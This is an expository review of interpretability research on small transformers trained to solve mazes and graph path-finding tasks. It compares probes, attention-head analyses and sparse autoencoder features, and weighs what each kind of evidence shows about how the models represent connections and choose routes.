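For *N* = 255, *B* = 16 and *D* = 1, the answer is 15. The obvious procedure, given the formula, is to calculate *B^D*, divide *N* by it, round down and take the remainder. The models were almost perfect at the task, and linear probes could read these intermediate quantities from the vector at the token for *D*. The probes predicted the quotient with an *R*² of 0.96, where 1 is perfect. These results are consistent with the models following the procedure, but don't establish that they did.

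Darade and Thorat tested this by replacing the information that the output positions received from the *D* token with the corresponding information from another prompt. If the output positions read the quotient there, using a prompt that differed only in *N* or only in *B* should have changed the answer, but the models always kept their original one. When the other prompt differed only in *D*, they switched to its answer 99.84% of the time. The output positions used the *D* token only for information about *D*, although its vector also contained the quotient. Some of the intermediate quantities were nearly as readable in untrained networks as in trained ones.

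Rodrigues and Kang (2026) found a similar gap in a maze-solving network in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*. Their model has 27 million parameters and refines two internal states, a slow "high-level" one and a fast "low-level" one, over several rounds. It receives a 30×30 maze as a grid with the blocked cells marked, not as a list of connections. Linear probes could read the walls from the model's states. From the high-level state, they could also tell with 95.7% accuracy whether the final path was a valid route from start to goal.

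To test whether the model depended on what the probes read, Rodrigues and Kang removed each probe's direction from the state:

$$z \leftarrow z - (z^{\top}\hat{w})\,\hat{w}$$

Here *z* is the internal state and *ŵ* is the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1. After this step, that particular probe can no longer extract any information from the state. Removing the probes' directions had a small effect on the model's answers, comparable to that of removing random directions, so the probes' directions had no special importance within the state. Removing the whole high-level state in every round, by contrast, reduced the share of valid paths by 32.5 percentage points.

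This result shows that a probe can be accurate without finding a direction that the model's behaviour depends on. It doesn't prove that the larger model doesn't use wall information, because the same information may also be present in other directions, which the model could still use after one is removed. The result also doesn't carry over directly to jirpy, which has a different architecture and has to assemble its map from scattered list entries.

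### A prediction made in advance

Researchers usually decide what a probe result means after they have seen it. In an unreviewed forum post from June 2026, one author described trying to predict probe results before training the models. The author hypothesized that a transformer encodes a feature in its residual stream if and only if it needs that feature to predict the next token. The author put the predictions in a public code repository, where anyone can check their dates.

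For the maze test, the author trained a six-layer transformer with two million parameters on 100,000 8×8 mazes. Late in a path, the model needs the current cell and the goal to choose the next cell, but no longer needs the starting cell. The hypothesis therefore implied that the residual stream would not contain the starting cell. The author predicted that a probe for it would score at most 0.10 higher on the trained model than on an untrained one.

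The author expected the model to encode distance in the maze, but the prediction failed. A small nonlinear probe identified the starting cell with an accuracy of 0.20 in the trained model and 0.05 in the untrained one. The hypothesis also failed a test on web server logs, where the model encoded a running count that the hypothesis had ruled out. The author now suspects that attention carries some input tokens forward whether or not they are still needed.

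On its own, this is weak evidence. An AI system wrote much of the code, and the author had not yet checked whether the maze model's steps were valid. The probe's accuracy was also only 0.20, so it was wrong four times out of five. The training data contained 1.5 million tokens, or about 15 per maze, which is far too few to list the 63 connections of a full 8×8 tree maze, so we can learn little from the experiment about maps like jirpy's. But if the result holds up, it is another reason not to assume that a model needs the information a probe can read from it.

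### Attempts to steer with the probes

If jirpy's probes had found the directions that the model uses, pushing the vector along one of them should add or remove a wall and change the path. Spies and colleagues report that earlier attempts at this kind of intervention failed on maze models with learned positional embeddings. They suspect that such models represent a connection with more than one feature, so editing along a single probe direction disturbs something else as well. If so, the map could still be causal even though the probes were unsuitable for editing it.

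## Attention heads: recording connections and choosing the next step

The probes show that jirpy's vectors contain information about the maze's walls, but not how that information got there or how the model uses it to choose a step. Only attention heads move information between tokens in a transformer, so answering both questions involves studying them. Researchers can describe in some detail how heads in Stan and Terry record each connection, but they know much less about how any of the maze models chooses a route.

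### Joining the two cells of a connection

Each connection in the adjacency list takes four tokens, so the semicolons are at positions 4, 8, 12 and so on, counting the list's opening marker as position 0. The second cell of each connection is one position before its semicolon, and the first cell is three before it.

Spies and colleagues found "connectivity heads" in the first layer of both models, which attend from each semicolon to these two positions. In Stan, three of the eight first-layer heads (3, 5 and 7, counting from 0) behave this way, and the other five show nothing similar. In Terry, all four first-layer heads behave this way. The pattern was typical of every maze the team examined.

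Attention lets the model use only the current and earlier tokens at each position, so a vector can record a connection only once both cells have appeared. In "(2,1) ↔ (1,1) ;", the vectors at (1,1) and the semicolon can contain the connection, but the vector at (2,1) cannot. The semicolon is the same token in every entry, which may leave more of its vector free to record the two cells.

Other transformers trained on graphs do something similar. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) studies a six-layer model that finds paths through trees. The model's prompts list each edge (a link between two nodes) as a pair of tokens, and its first-layer head copies the first node to the position of the second. A linear probe for the whole edge at the second node's position had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy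 on which 1 is perfect) of 0.11 before the first layer and 1.00 after it. At the first node's position, the score after that layer was only 0.19, as expected from the one-way rule. *Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing* (2025) also identifies token merging as a core mechanism across several graph tasks.

### Even and odd cells

A head's output depends on its OV matrix, which multiplies the vectors that the head attends to. In the first layer, these vectors are still the model's embeddings, so Spies and colleagues could multiply each cell's embedding by a head's OV matrix and measure the length of the result. A long result means that the head leaves a strong trace of that cell at the semicolon. The head writes almost nothing about a cell with a short result, even when it attends to that cell.

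For Stan, these lengths form a chessboard pattern on the maze grid. A cell is even if its row and column numbers add up to an even number, and odd otherwise. Head 3 writes mainly even cells, while heads 5 and 7 write mainly odd ones. Neighbouring cells always differ in parity, so every connection has one even cell and one odd cell. Head 3 can copy the even cell and head 7 the odd one, regardless of their order in the list.

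If Stan processed the 3×3 example in this way, its heads would attend as follows at the first four semicolons:

| Entry | Position of semicolon | Head 3 (even cell) | Head 7 (odd cell) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2,1) ↔ (1,1) ; | 4 | (1,1), one back | (2,1), three back |
| (0,1) ↔ (0,0) ; | 8 | (0,0), one back | (0,1), three back |
| (2,2) ↔ (1,2) ; | 12 | (2,2), three back | (1,2), one back |
| (2,0) ↔ (1,0) ; | 16 | (2,0), three back | (1,0), one back |

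The heads' combined record of a connection is the sum

$$\sum_{h}\sum_{c} a_c^h\, W_{OV}^h\, t_c$$

where *h* runs over the three connectivity heads, *c* over the two cells of the connection, *t_c* is a cell's embedding, and *a* is the share of attention that the head gives to that cell. Suppose that heads 3 and 7 divide the first entry perfectly and we leave head 5 aside. The record is then head 3's version of (1,1) plus head 7's version of (2,1), and it would be the same if the list gave the cells in the opposite order. In Stan, these sums closely match features that an SAE finds independently.

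A single head could also record a connection without splitting the cells by parity, by giving half its attention to each cell and writing a mixture of the two. Each semicolon has only one pair to record, so the mixture would be enough to identify the connection. Stan's head 5 often splits its attention this way and sometimes substitutes for head 7.

### How the heads find the right cells

Where a head attends depends on how well the query at one position matches the key at another. In Stan's first layer, the vector at each position is the sum of a token embedding *t* and a position embedding *p*. Leaving out rescaling and constant terms, the match between positions *i* and *j* is

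$$(t_i + p_i)^{\top} W_{QK}\,(t_j + p_j) = t_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, t_j + p_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, p_j + \text{mixed terms}$$

where *W_QK* combines the matrices that produce the queries and keys. The first term on the right depends only on which tokens stand at the two positions, and the next only on the positions themselves. Spies and colleagues examined each of these separately.

The position term for head 3 shows a band of strong matches on every fourth row, roughly along the diagonal. The team thinks this is probably why semicolons attend one or three positions back. In the token term, the strongest pattern is in the semicolon's query, which best matches the keys of even cells in head 3 and of odd cells in heads 5 and 7. The heads therefore appear to use position to narrow the choice to the connection's two cells, and parity to select which one to copy. The same chessboard pattern of even and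 odd cells appears in the OV matrices, so each head attends most to the cells that it writes most strongly.

Terry's heads are harder to describe. At every semicolon, at least one of them attends strongly to the tokens one and three positions back, but the chessboard pattern is much fainter in their OV matrices. Each head seems to favour even or odd cells only within some regions of the maze. It is therefore hard to tell what each head contributes to a given connection, although all the information needed to record the connection reaches the semicolon.

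The attention patterns and matrices show what the heads write at the semicolons, but not whether later layers read it. Spies and colleagues therefore treated the idea that these heads build a map for later layers as a hypothesis to test by other means.

### Stan's shift after position 100

In long adjacency lists, Stan's three connectivity heads shift their attention after position 100 to the previous connection's cells, five and seven positions back. Terry's heads attend one and three positions back throughout. Spies and colleagues illustrate the shift with a 6×6 maze whose list runs to position 140, which covers 35 connections, the number in a full 6×6 tree maze.

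The team attributes Stan's failure on mazes with more connections than it saw in training to its learned positional embeddings. The shift in attention may explain this failure, but the team did not test whether it does. It may also not be the whole explanation. If every semicolon after position 100 recorded the previous connection, one connection would appear twice and the last would be missing, but Stan would still have a record of 34 of the 35 connections.

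The embeddings of later positions could also cause problems. In a full 5×5 training maze, the positions just after 96 hold the origin, the target and then the path, so Stan would have learned to use their embeddings for those tokens rather than for connections. A longer connection list also pushes the origin, target and path to later positions than usual. These changes could disrupt heads in any layer, not only those that record connections. An experiment could separate the explanations by forcing the connectivity heads to attend one and three positions back in a long list and checking whether Stan then solves the maze.

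### Measuring a head's direct effect on the next token

Ivanitskiy and colleagues used direct logit attribution on hallway to look for heads that help choose the next step. A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities. The final vector is the sum of what the model's components add, so researchers can estimate how much of a score comes directly from any one head.

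The team calculated the contribution of head *h* in layer *l* as

$$C_{l,h} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(p,c) \in D} \text{LayerNorm}\big(R_{l,h}(p)\big) \cdot \big(E(c) - r(c)\big)$$

Here *D* is a set of prompts *p*, each with its correct next token *c*, and *R_{l,h}*(*p*) is the head's output. LayerNorm is the model's rescaling step, *E*(*c*) is the embedding of the correct token, and *r*(*c*) is the average embedding of all the other tokens. Subtracting the average matters because a head that raises every token's score equally does not change the probabilities. If a head's output has a dot product of 3 with the correct cell's embedding and 0.5 with the average of the others, it contributes 2.5 in favour of the correct cell. Ivanitskiy and colleagues note that, as far as they know, computing *r*(*c*) this way is not common practice.

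Direct logit attribution misses heads that act through other components. A head that copies the cells of a connection to a semicolon does not directly raise the score of any particular next step, so it may receive almost no credit, even if every later head depends on it. The method is therefore better at finding the last stages of a computation than the earlier ones.

Hallway's training also limits what the method can reveal. The team's tests used held-out corridors, where only the first step involves a choice, so heads that score well on later steps may play no part in choosing between routes.

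### Hallway's adjacency head

Ivanitskiy and colleagues used attribution scores to identify head 3 in layer 5, the last of hallway's six layers (numbered from 0). They named it an adjacency head. In 200 samples, its attention from the current cell of a path fell overwhelmingly on the tokens of cells reachable in one step.

Hallway's embeddings are the same in every maze, so they could not produce this pattern alone. In the 3×3 example, a wall separates (0,0) from (1,0). An adjacency head that attends from (0,0) to (0,1) but not to (1,0) must use information about the connections in that prompt.

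The separation was imperfect, as some of the head's attention went to cells at other odd path lengths. The team explains this by the parity of the grid. Each step changes parity, so any path between two neighbouring cells has an odd number of steps. The path from (0,0) around a wall to (1,0), for example, takes seven. The stray attention suggests that the head sometimes attends to a neighbour behind a wall. This could contribute to hallway's steps through walls, although nobody has tested whether more stray attention makes such a step more likely.

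To follow a corridor, the model also needs some way to lower the scores of visited cells, because one of the open neighbours is usually the cell that the path has just left. At (2,2) in the example, the open neighbours are (1,2) and (2,1), and the path came from (1,2). In Brinkmann and colleagues' tree model, each token already in the path lowers its own score. The maze team did not identify a component with this role in hallway.

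Ivanitskiy and colleagues examined two other hallway heads. Head 0 in layer 5 attends to recent occurrences of the current cell, especially the one between the target markers. The current cell appears there only when it is the target, so the head could help the model recognise when to end the path, but this is a guess from its attention pattern.

Head 2 in layer 1 consistently attends to the marker that closes the target. The team suggests that it is part of an induction head working in reverse. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. In reverse, a later head would attend to the target cell, the token just before the closing marker. The model could use this information to choose a branch or to decide when the path is complete. The team did not trace the later head that this hypothesis requires.

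### When open neighbours become more probable

The Tuned Lens shows the same process in jirpy. After layer 2, connected neighbours gained probability relative to neighbours in general, and the difference grew gradually through the later layers.

The team suggests that heads like the adjacency head may be responsible for this later refinement, but it found the adjacency head in hallway and the change in probability in a different model, jirpy. The lens may also extract information from an early layer that jirpy does not use until later, or uses differently. The lens shows that the vectors after layer 2 make the open neighbours easier to predict, but it does not show that jirpy has narrowed its choice to them by then.

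All this evidence about the next step is correlational. Ivanitskiy and colleagues describe their attribution analysis that way, and they left ablations, which test the effect of disabling a component, to future work. In the published abstract, they claim only "preliminary evidence" for adjacency heads that "may play a role" in computing valid paths. On their poster, they list the causal role of these structures, and the circuit they belong to, as open questions.

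A direct test would be to replace the adjacency head's output with its average over many mazes. If hallway's paths then crossed walls much more often, the head would matter for keeping to the passages. If nothing changed, the head might be irrelevant, or another head might compensate for the loss.

### How the models choose at a fork

Neither core paper recovers the algorithm that selects a route. A connectivity head records that two cells are connected, and an adjacency head attends to the cells that are one step away. At a fork, there are several such cells, and the functions of these heads don't explain how the model chooses the correct one.

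Suppose the path in the 3×3 maze started at (2,1) and had to reach (0,0). The model could go up to (1,1), left to (2,0) or right to (2,2). Both (1,1) and (2,0) are closer to the target on the grid than the start is, but they lead to dead ends. The correct first step is to (2,2), which is farther away. To choose it reliably, a model needs information about connections several steps ahead.

Studies of related tasks have identified two mechanisms that could provide this information. One traces the route backwards from the goal, and the other gradually extends a record of what each node can reach. Nobody has shown that either operates in a maze model.

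### Working backwards from the goal

Brinkmann and colleagues trained their model on 150,000 random binary trees with 16 nodes each. The prompt lists a tree's edges in shuffled order, followed by the goal, which is always a leaf, and then the root. The model writes the path from the root to the goal. Like hallway, it has about 1.2 million parameters, but it has only one attention head per layer. It wrote the entire path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 unseen trees.

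The model solves most of the task by backward chaining. After the first layer, it has joined the two nodes of each edge and has a copy of the goal at the position from which it must predict the next step. A head in the next layer finds the edge that leads to the goal and copies the node at its other end. A head in each later layer does the same from the node just copied, moving one level up the tree. Brinkmann and colleagues call these deduction heads. If the edge list contains the pair [A][B] and the model has reached B, a deduction head copies A.

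In the example that starts at (2,1), a similar procedure would begin at the target (0,0) and collect (0,1), (0,2), (1,2) and (2,2) in turn. Since (2,2) connects to the current cell, it is the next step.

The team tested this account with causal scrubbing. If the head in layer *ℓ* writes only the node that is *ℓ* − 1 edges above the goal, then its output should be interchangeable between any two trees that have the same node there. The researchers swapped the outputs between such trees and measured how much of the model's performance survived:

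$$L_{CS} = \frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}} - L_{\text{random}}}{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{random}}}$$

Here the *L* terms on the right are the prediction losses with the swapped outputs, for uniform guessing, and for the intact model. A result of 1 means the swap did no harm, and 0 means the model became no better than guessing. The result was close to 1 for paths of up to five edges, which is the most a six-layer model can climb after using its first layer to join the edges. This swap result is much stronger evidence than an attention pattern because it tests what the head's output contributes to the answer.

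For longer paths, the model runs several chains in parallel. It stores them at tokens it no longer needs for anything else, such as commas, and then joins overlapping pieces. Replacing the vectors at these "register tokens" with vectors from other trees did not change performance for goals up to four edges away and hardly changed it at five, but reduced it significantly beyond that. The model therefore relies on the stored chains when the goal is too far away for a single chain to reach.

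As a fallback, the heads in the last two layers favour children of the current node that are not leaves. They attend to every edge except those that start at the current node, and each edge they attend to lowers the score of the node it leads to and raises the score of the node it comes from. These effects roughly cancel for most nodes, but the scores of the current node's children are not lowered. Hallway's adjacency head, by contrast, attends directly to the open neighbours. Two heads can both help a model find the next node while attending to nearly opposite sets of tokens, which is a good reason not to infer a head's function from its attention alone.

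A maze model could not use backward chaining unchanged. In Brinkmann and colleagues' trees, every node except the root has exactly one parent, and separate tokens mark the parent and child in each edge, so each node has only one path to the root. An adjacency list for a maze doesn't indicate which cell of a connection is closer to the origin. A model tracing back from the target would have to avoid returning to the cell it had just left, and at a fork it would have to follow several branches or choose between them. Brinkmann and colleagues analysed only prompts that list the edges from the leaves upwards, although preliminary observations suggested similar mechanisms for other orders.

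*From Memories to Maps* (2025) provides some evidence of backward processing in a task with an explicit maze. It examines transformers that learn to reach a reward in tree mazes from records of earlier moves in their prompts. The researchers could decode from the tokens for these moves whether each move lay on the path to the reward. The way accuracy varied with distance suggested that the model tags the path starting at the reward and working outwards. If so, the model stores the result of the search in the tokens for earlier moves instead of building it up at the position where it chooses the next step.

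### Growing sets of reachable nodes

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on directed graphs without cycles, in which each edge can be followed only one way. Given the edges, a start and a goal, the model must output the next node on a path from the start to the goal. They found a mechanism in these models that works on all parts of a graph at once.

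In the proposed algorithm, the vector for each node stores a set of nodes reachable from that node. At first, this set includes only nearby nodes. In each layer, attention copies the set stored for a node at the edge of the current set, and the model merges the two sets. For example, if node 1's set contains node 3 and node 3's set contains node 5, node 1's set will contain node 5 after the merge. The model may also work in reverse and store the nodes from which each node can be reached.

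Merging sets can cover distance much faster than climbing one edge per layer. If every set extends *s* steps, merging two of them can extend the reach to 2*s*, so *k* layers can cover up to

$$2^k$$

steps. Stan and Terry have six layers, of which the first records the connections. With the remaining five, a single backward chain would cover five steps, while repeated merging could in principle cover 32. The longest possible path in a 5×5 maze has 24 steps.

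Saparov and colleagues looked for the algorithm by altering individual attention weights and input tokens to find which operations affected the answer and what information each one used. They counted an example as explained if an unbroken series of merges carried every node on the path to the final prediction. The algorithm explained between 92% and 99% of examples at every distance tested for a model trained on a balanced range of difficulties, compared with at most 5% for an untrained model. The merges did not always combine the largest sets available, so the reach grew more slowly than the theoretical maximum.

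This analysis does not transfer directly to maze models, because it covers models in which every token can attend to every other. In a maze model, tokens cannot attend to later ones, so an early semicolon can never collect connections that appear later in the list, and the merging would have to take place at later tokens. Saparov and colleagues also trained decoder-only models with rotary embeddings, the same general type as Terry, but they used them to study how learning becomes harder on larger graphs, not to identify the algorithm.

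Reachability is also less informative in a maze, because every connection works in both directions. From (2,1), the target (0,0) is reachable through all three neighbours if the path may double back. The model therefore could not choose a direction from a list of reachable cells alone. It would need to store which cells can be reached through each connection without doubling back, or how many steps away each cell is.

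The training examples may matter as much as the architecture. Saparov and colleagues measure difficulty by "lookahead", roughly how far the model must search before it can distinguish the correct branch from the others. In the maze that starts at (2,1), the route has five steps, but one wrong branch ends after one step and the other after two. A model that looked two steps ahead could rule out both without tracing the route to the target.

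When the team trained a model on simple random graphs, in which long lookaheads are rare, its accuracy fell from 93% at a lookahead of four to 26% at five. A model trained on a balanced range of lookaheads stayed nearly perfect. Random mazes may also contain too few hard forks to teach a general search. If so, Stan and Terry could have reached their high scores partly through shortcuts. Testing them on forks grouped by lookahead would help show whether they did.

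A maze model may also use neither mechanism. *Spectral Journey* (2025) reports that transformers trained to predict shortest paths learned an embedding in which distances between edges help find the route. The embedding correlates with a mathematical decomposition of the "line graph", which treats each edge as a point and links two points if their edges share a node. In a maze, the points would be the connections, and Stan and Terry gather each connection at a single semicolon. A model with suitable distances between these records could choose the connection closest to the target without tracing the route step by step.

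## Sparse autoencoders: features for single connections

By the end of the first layer, the connectivity heads in Stan and Terry have copied information about both cells of a connection to its semicolon token. Spies and colleagues wanted to know how the connection is represented there, and whether it has its own direction that they could strengthen or weaken. They trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for each model on the residual stream after the first layer's attention heads and MLP had added their outputs.

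### The training objective

An SAE has an encoder that computes the list of feature strengths *f* from a residual stream vector *x*:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(Wx + c)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each feature is either off or has a positive strength. In its usual form, the training objective is to minimise

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k f_k$$

Here *x̂* is the reconstructed vector, and λ sets the weight of the penalty on total feature strength relative to the reconstruction error. Implementations normally fix the length of each feature's direction *d_k*, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to compensate.

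The penalty is the main reason the features are interpretable. With four times as many features as dimensions, infinitely many combinations of features can rebuild any given vector exactly, so accuracy alone would not favour one over another. The penalty favours combinations that use only a few directions. If the vector at a semicolon consists largely of a pattern for one connection, the penalty is lowest when that pattern has a direction of its own.

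The team trained the SAEs with λ = 0.01 for about a million steps, in batches of 1,024 examples. It chose its settings from a sweep of SAEs on layers 2 to 4 of Terry, where the trends were consistent across layers, and then used the same settings for the first block of both models.

### Ghost gradients

During training, some features in an SAE may stop responding to any input. ReLU then always outputs zero for them, and because small changes to their weights don't change this, ordinary training cannot revive them. These dead features waste capacity. Spies and colleagues adopted a remedy called ghost gradients, which Anthropic proposed in *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal research notes.

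The method computes the part of the vector that the SAE did not reconstruct. It then runs the dead features alone, with an exponential function in place of ReLU, and scales their combined output to half the length of the missing part. The difference between this output and the missing part becomes an extra term in the training objective, rescaled to match the size of the ordinary reconstruction error. The exponential and its slope are always positive, so training can adjust the dead features, and the extra term pushes them towards reconstructing the missing part.

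Anthropic later dropped ghost gradients from the training recipe on its Transformer Circuits Thread because fewer than 1% of features end up dead without them. This matters little for the maze results, since a poor remedy for dead features would leave an SAE with fewer useful features but would not make the remaining ones false.

### Reconstruction

| Measure | Terry | Stan |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0.000287 | 0.000635 |
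| Total feature strength per token | 10.7 | 9.53 |
| Active features per token | 20.9 | 28.4 |
| Token error, intact model | 8.18 | 6.35 |
| Token error, vectors set to zero | 8.52 | 8.61 |
| Token error, vectors replaced by SAE reconstructions | 8.18 | 6.35 |

About 1% of Terry's features and 1.4% of Stan's are active on an average token, so the SAEs are sparse. Their reconstruction errors look tiny, but they are hard to judge without the typical size of the vectors, which the paper does not report.

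The last three rows come from a patching test. Spies and colleagues replaced the model's own vectors with the SAE's reconstructions, ran the remaining layers, and measured the model's error in predicting the tokens. If the SAE had lost information that the later layers use, the error should have risen. It stayed the same to two decimal places in both models, and the team concludes that the SAEs capture all the relevant information.

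Setting the vectors to zero shows how much damage the test can detect. A common way to combine the three errors is the share of the damage that the SAE avoids:

$$\frac{E_{\text{zero}} - E_{\text{SAE}}}{E_{\text{zero}} - E_{\text{intact}}}$$

This share is 100% for both models, but rounding makes it less precise for Terry. The error figures for the intact model and the SAE could differ by almost 0.01 and still round to the same number. That difference would be less than 0.5% of the 2.26 increase in error that zeroing caused in Stan, but up to about 3% of the 0.34 increase in Terry.

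Terry's error rose by only 4%, which is strange for a more basic reason. If the team zeroed the vectors at every position, the later layers had no information about the maze, origin or target, and Terry could not have solved anything. This measure would then hardly distinguish a model that solves 94.3% of mazes from one that has not received a maze.

The paper does not define its "token reconstruction error". If it is the usual prediction loss, then both intact models score worse than blind guessing. The vocabulary contains 49 cells, eight markers, the connector and the semicolon, so giving all 59 tokens equal probability would produce a loss of

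$$\ln 59 \approx 4.1$$

or 5.9 if measured in bits. A good maze solver could exceed this if the average includes the adjacency list and training ignored the model's predictions there. Ivanitskiy and colleagues trained jirpy in this way, on the tokens of the path only. A model trained like that can make confident and badly wrong predictions throughout the list at no cost. Spies and colleagues do not specify which tokens counted in Stan's and Terry's training, so this is only a possible explanation.

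If it is right, the average could conceal serious damage to the path. With a full 5×5 maze and a path of ten cells, the whole sequence has 116 tokens, of which the path and its closing marker account for 11. Suppose zeroing raised the error on those 11 tokens by 3.6, roughly the difference between near-perfect prediction and guessing, and left the others unchanged. The average would then rise by

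$$3.6 \times \frac{11}{116} \approx 0.34$$

which is what happened in Terry. The same dilution would apply to any damage the SAE did to the path. A more informative test would be the share of mazes that each model still solves with the reconstructions in place. The team shows one example in which Terry's path stayed the same, but does not report that share.

Even a perfect reconstruction would not show that the features reflect something the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models of various sizes and on copies with random parameters. In many settings, common measures of SAE quality were similar for both. Evidence that the maze features reflect something learned therefore has to come from what the individual features correspond to and what happens when someone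 changes them.

### Finding the features that mark a connection

To find the features for a given connection, Spies and colleagues first compared the features active in mazes with and without it. This worked for some connections but not others.

Features for a single connection were hard to isolate because adding a connection can change other features. In the 3×3 example, adding (0,0)-(1,0) also shortens the correct path, so features that help to represent the path change. Comparing the two mazes picks up both sets of changes. The relevant features also differed in how much their strengths changed, so the team could not identify them by taking only the largest changes.

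The team then used decision trees, which classify an input through a series of threshold tests, such as whether feature 250 is stronger than some cut-off. Unlike a linear probe, which gives some weight to every input, a small tree uses only a few, and it is easy to see which ones. Each tree took the 2,048 feature strengths from a single semicolon and predicted whether a particular connection was present. The team used 10,000 examples per connection, half with the connection and half without, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

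Reading the features at the semicolon that closes the connection avoids much of the earlier problem. That semicolon comes before the origin, the target and the path, so its vector cannot contain anything about the route.

A connection that the maze lacks has no semicolon, so its negative examples must come from somewhere else. The most natural source is the semicolons of other connections, but the paper does not explain how the team selected them. If the team did use those, the trees learned to recognise which connection a semicolon closes. That is a narrower task than the one for jirpy's probes, which had to determine from one vector whether a wall stood anywhere in the maze.

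Trees also tend to understate how many features carry a piece of information. Once one feature separates the examples, the tree leaves out any others that carry the same information. If a tree uses a single feature, that feature is enough to identify the connection, but others may encode it too.

### One feature in Terry, two in Stan

In Terry, one feature was almost always enough to represent a connection. Feature 250, for example, represents the connection (1,2)-(1,3), and each of the other connections has its own feature. Spies and colleagues remark on how clean this encoding is, given how hard it is to separate what Terry's four connectivity heads do.

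Stan's trees used two features for each connection. One was specific to the connection, as in Terry. The other, feature 1422, appeared in the trees for all connections. The team describes feature 1422 as a somewhat generic semicolon feature, and calls the pairing a compositional code because the two features together represent the connection.

The examples that activate these features most strongly fit this description. In both models, the features specific to the connection (4,4)-(4,5) respond at the semicolon that closes it, whatever entries surround it. Stan's five strongest examples include both (4,4) ↔ (4,5) and (4,5) ↔ (4,4), so its feature does not depend on the order of the cells. This is expected if one head copies the even cell and another copies the odd one. Terry's five strongest examples all have (4,4) first. That could be chance, or Terry's feature could respond somewhat more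 weakly to the reverse order.

The role of feature 1422 in the trees is not entirely clear. Its strength must vary between semicolons, because a feature that was equally strong at all of them could not help to tell one connection from another. This variation may change how strong the specific feature has to be to indicate the connection. The role of feature 1422 would also depend on how the team chose its negative examples.

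Spies and colleagues trained another SAE on Stan and found the same two-part code, which makes it unlikely that the generic feature was an accident of one training run. The sparsity penalty also gives some reason to take it seriously. Suppose that every connection's vector contained the same shared part *s* in addition to its own part *v*. With directions of fixed length, one combined feature would cost an amount proportional to the length of the sum, and two separate features would cost the sum of the lengths. Since

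$$\lVert s + v \rVert \le \lVert s \rVert + \lVert v \rVert$$

the combined feature is never more expensive. An SAE with 2,048 features has ample room for 84 combined ones, one for each possible connection in a 7×7 grid. That it kept a separate generic feature suggests that the shared part varies in strength independently of the connection.

Spies and colleagues' explanation for the two codes would fit this. They speculate that Stan imperfectly separates its record of the maze from the positional information that its learned embeddings add to the residual stream, whereas Terry's rotary embeddings add none. They do not report whether feature 1422 changes with a semicolon's position in the list, which would help test the explanation. The explanation also rests on one model of each type, and the two differ in their number of heads as well as in their embeddings.

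### Why steering along probe directions may have failed

Spies and colleagues use Stan's code to explain why earlier attempts to edit maze models along probe directions had failed. A linear probe learns whatever direction best separates vectors with a connection from those without it. If both of Stan's features help to separate them, the probe's direction *w* will contain some of each:

$$w = \alpha\, d_{\text{specific}} + \beta\, d_{\text{generic}} + \dots$$

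Moving the vector along *w* to add a connection then also changes the generic feature by an amount proportional to β. The later layers receive a semicolon vector unlike any from training, so the edit may fail even though the probe decodes the connection accurately. With an SAE, the researcher can change the specific feature without changing the generic one. In a model like Terry, with one feature per connection, the probe and the SAE should find nearly the same direction, and editing along either should work.

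This account is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Ivanitskiy and colleagues published no interventions with their probes and left those to future work, so there is no record of which vectors were edited or how strongly. Their published probes use jirpy's vector at PATH_START, whereas Stan's two features come from single semicolons after the first block. Nobody has trained an SAE on jirpy, so we do not know whether it has a generic feature.

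The probe directions may also have failed because the model did not rely on them. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* examines models that track nested brackets, where a closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. Several facts about the nesting could be read from the models' vectors, but removing the small sets of directions that held them had comparatively little effect. Blocking attention to the most recent open bracket sharply reduced accuracy over long distances. The models seem to have fetched this information from the earlier token when they needed it. If jirpy likewise looks up connections at their semicolons as it writes the path, an edit at PATH_START would have little effect regardless of how many features encode a connection.

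Spies and colleagues conclude that SAEs are generally better than linear probes at isolating world models. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* reaches a similar conclusion from a model trained on Othello. For mazes, researchers have so far only compared probes in one model with SAEs in two others, at different tokens and layers. A fair test would be to train probes on activations at the semicolons in Stan and Terry, then steer both models with them. If the team's explanation is right, the probes should steer Terry well and Stan badly.

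### Checking the features against the attention heads

Analyzing the heads and the features produced two largely independent accounts of how the models record a connection. The head analysis used the model's weights and attention patterns, with no SAE, and the decision trees used only the SAE's output. Spies and colleagues compared the two accounts in two ways.

The first comparison was between directions. For each connection, the team added up what Stan's heads 3, 5 and 7 write at the semicolon about its two cells, using attention values averaged over 100 examples. It then calculated the cosine similarity between this sum *u* and the SAE's direction *v* for the same connection:

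$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

A value of 1 means the two directions are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. Two random directions in a 512-dimensional space typically have a similarity within about 0.04 of zero, so even a moderate value is unlikely to occur by chance.

The team reports excellent agreement for Stan, but only after it had taken the generic feature into account. The direction that matched the heads was

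$$v = d_{\text{specific}} - 0.6\, d_{\text{generic}}$$

with the coefficient chosen to make the similarity as high as possible. Fitting a number to the result one hopes to see calls for some caution. Here the risk is limited, because the same number applies to every connection and contains no information about which feature belongs with which pair of cells. It can reveal a match between particular features and particular cells, but could hardly create one.

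The minus sign is harder to interpret. Feature strengths cannot be negative, so the SAE never rebuilds a semicolon's vector by subtracting the generic feature. The specific directions may all contain some of the generic direction, and this shared part may come from the semicolon's own embedding, its positional embedding or the MLP rather than from the heads' copies of the two cells. If so, subtracting it would leave only what the heads contribute.

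A mismatch in direction would not have proved that the two accounts conflict, either. The MLP acts after the heads and before the SAE reads the vector, so it may change a direction that the heads wrote. A feature's direction can also differ somewhat from the vector that activates it. The second comparison avoids both problems by changing the heads' outputs and observing the features.

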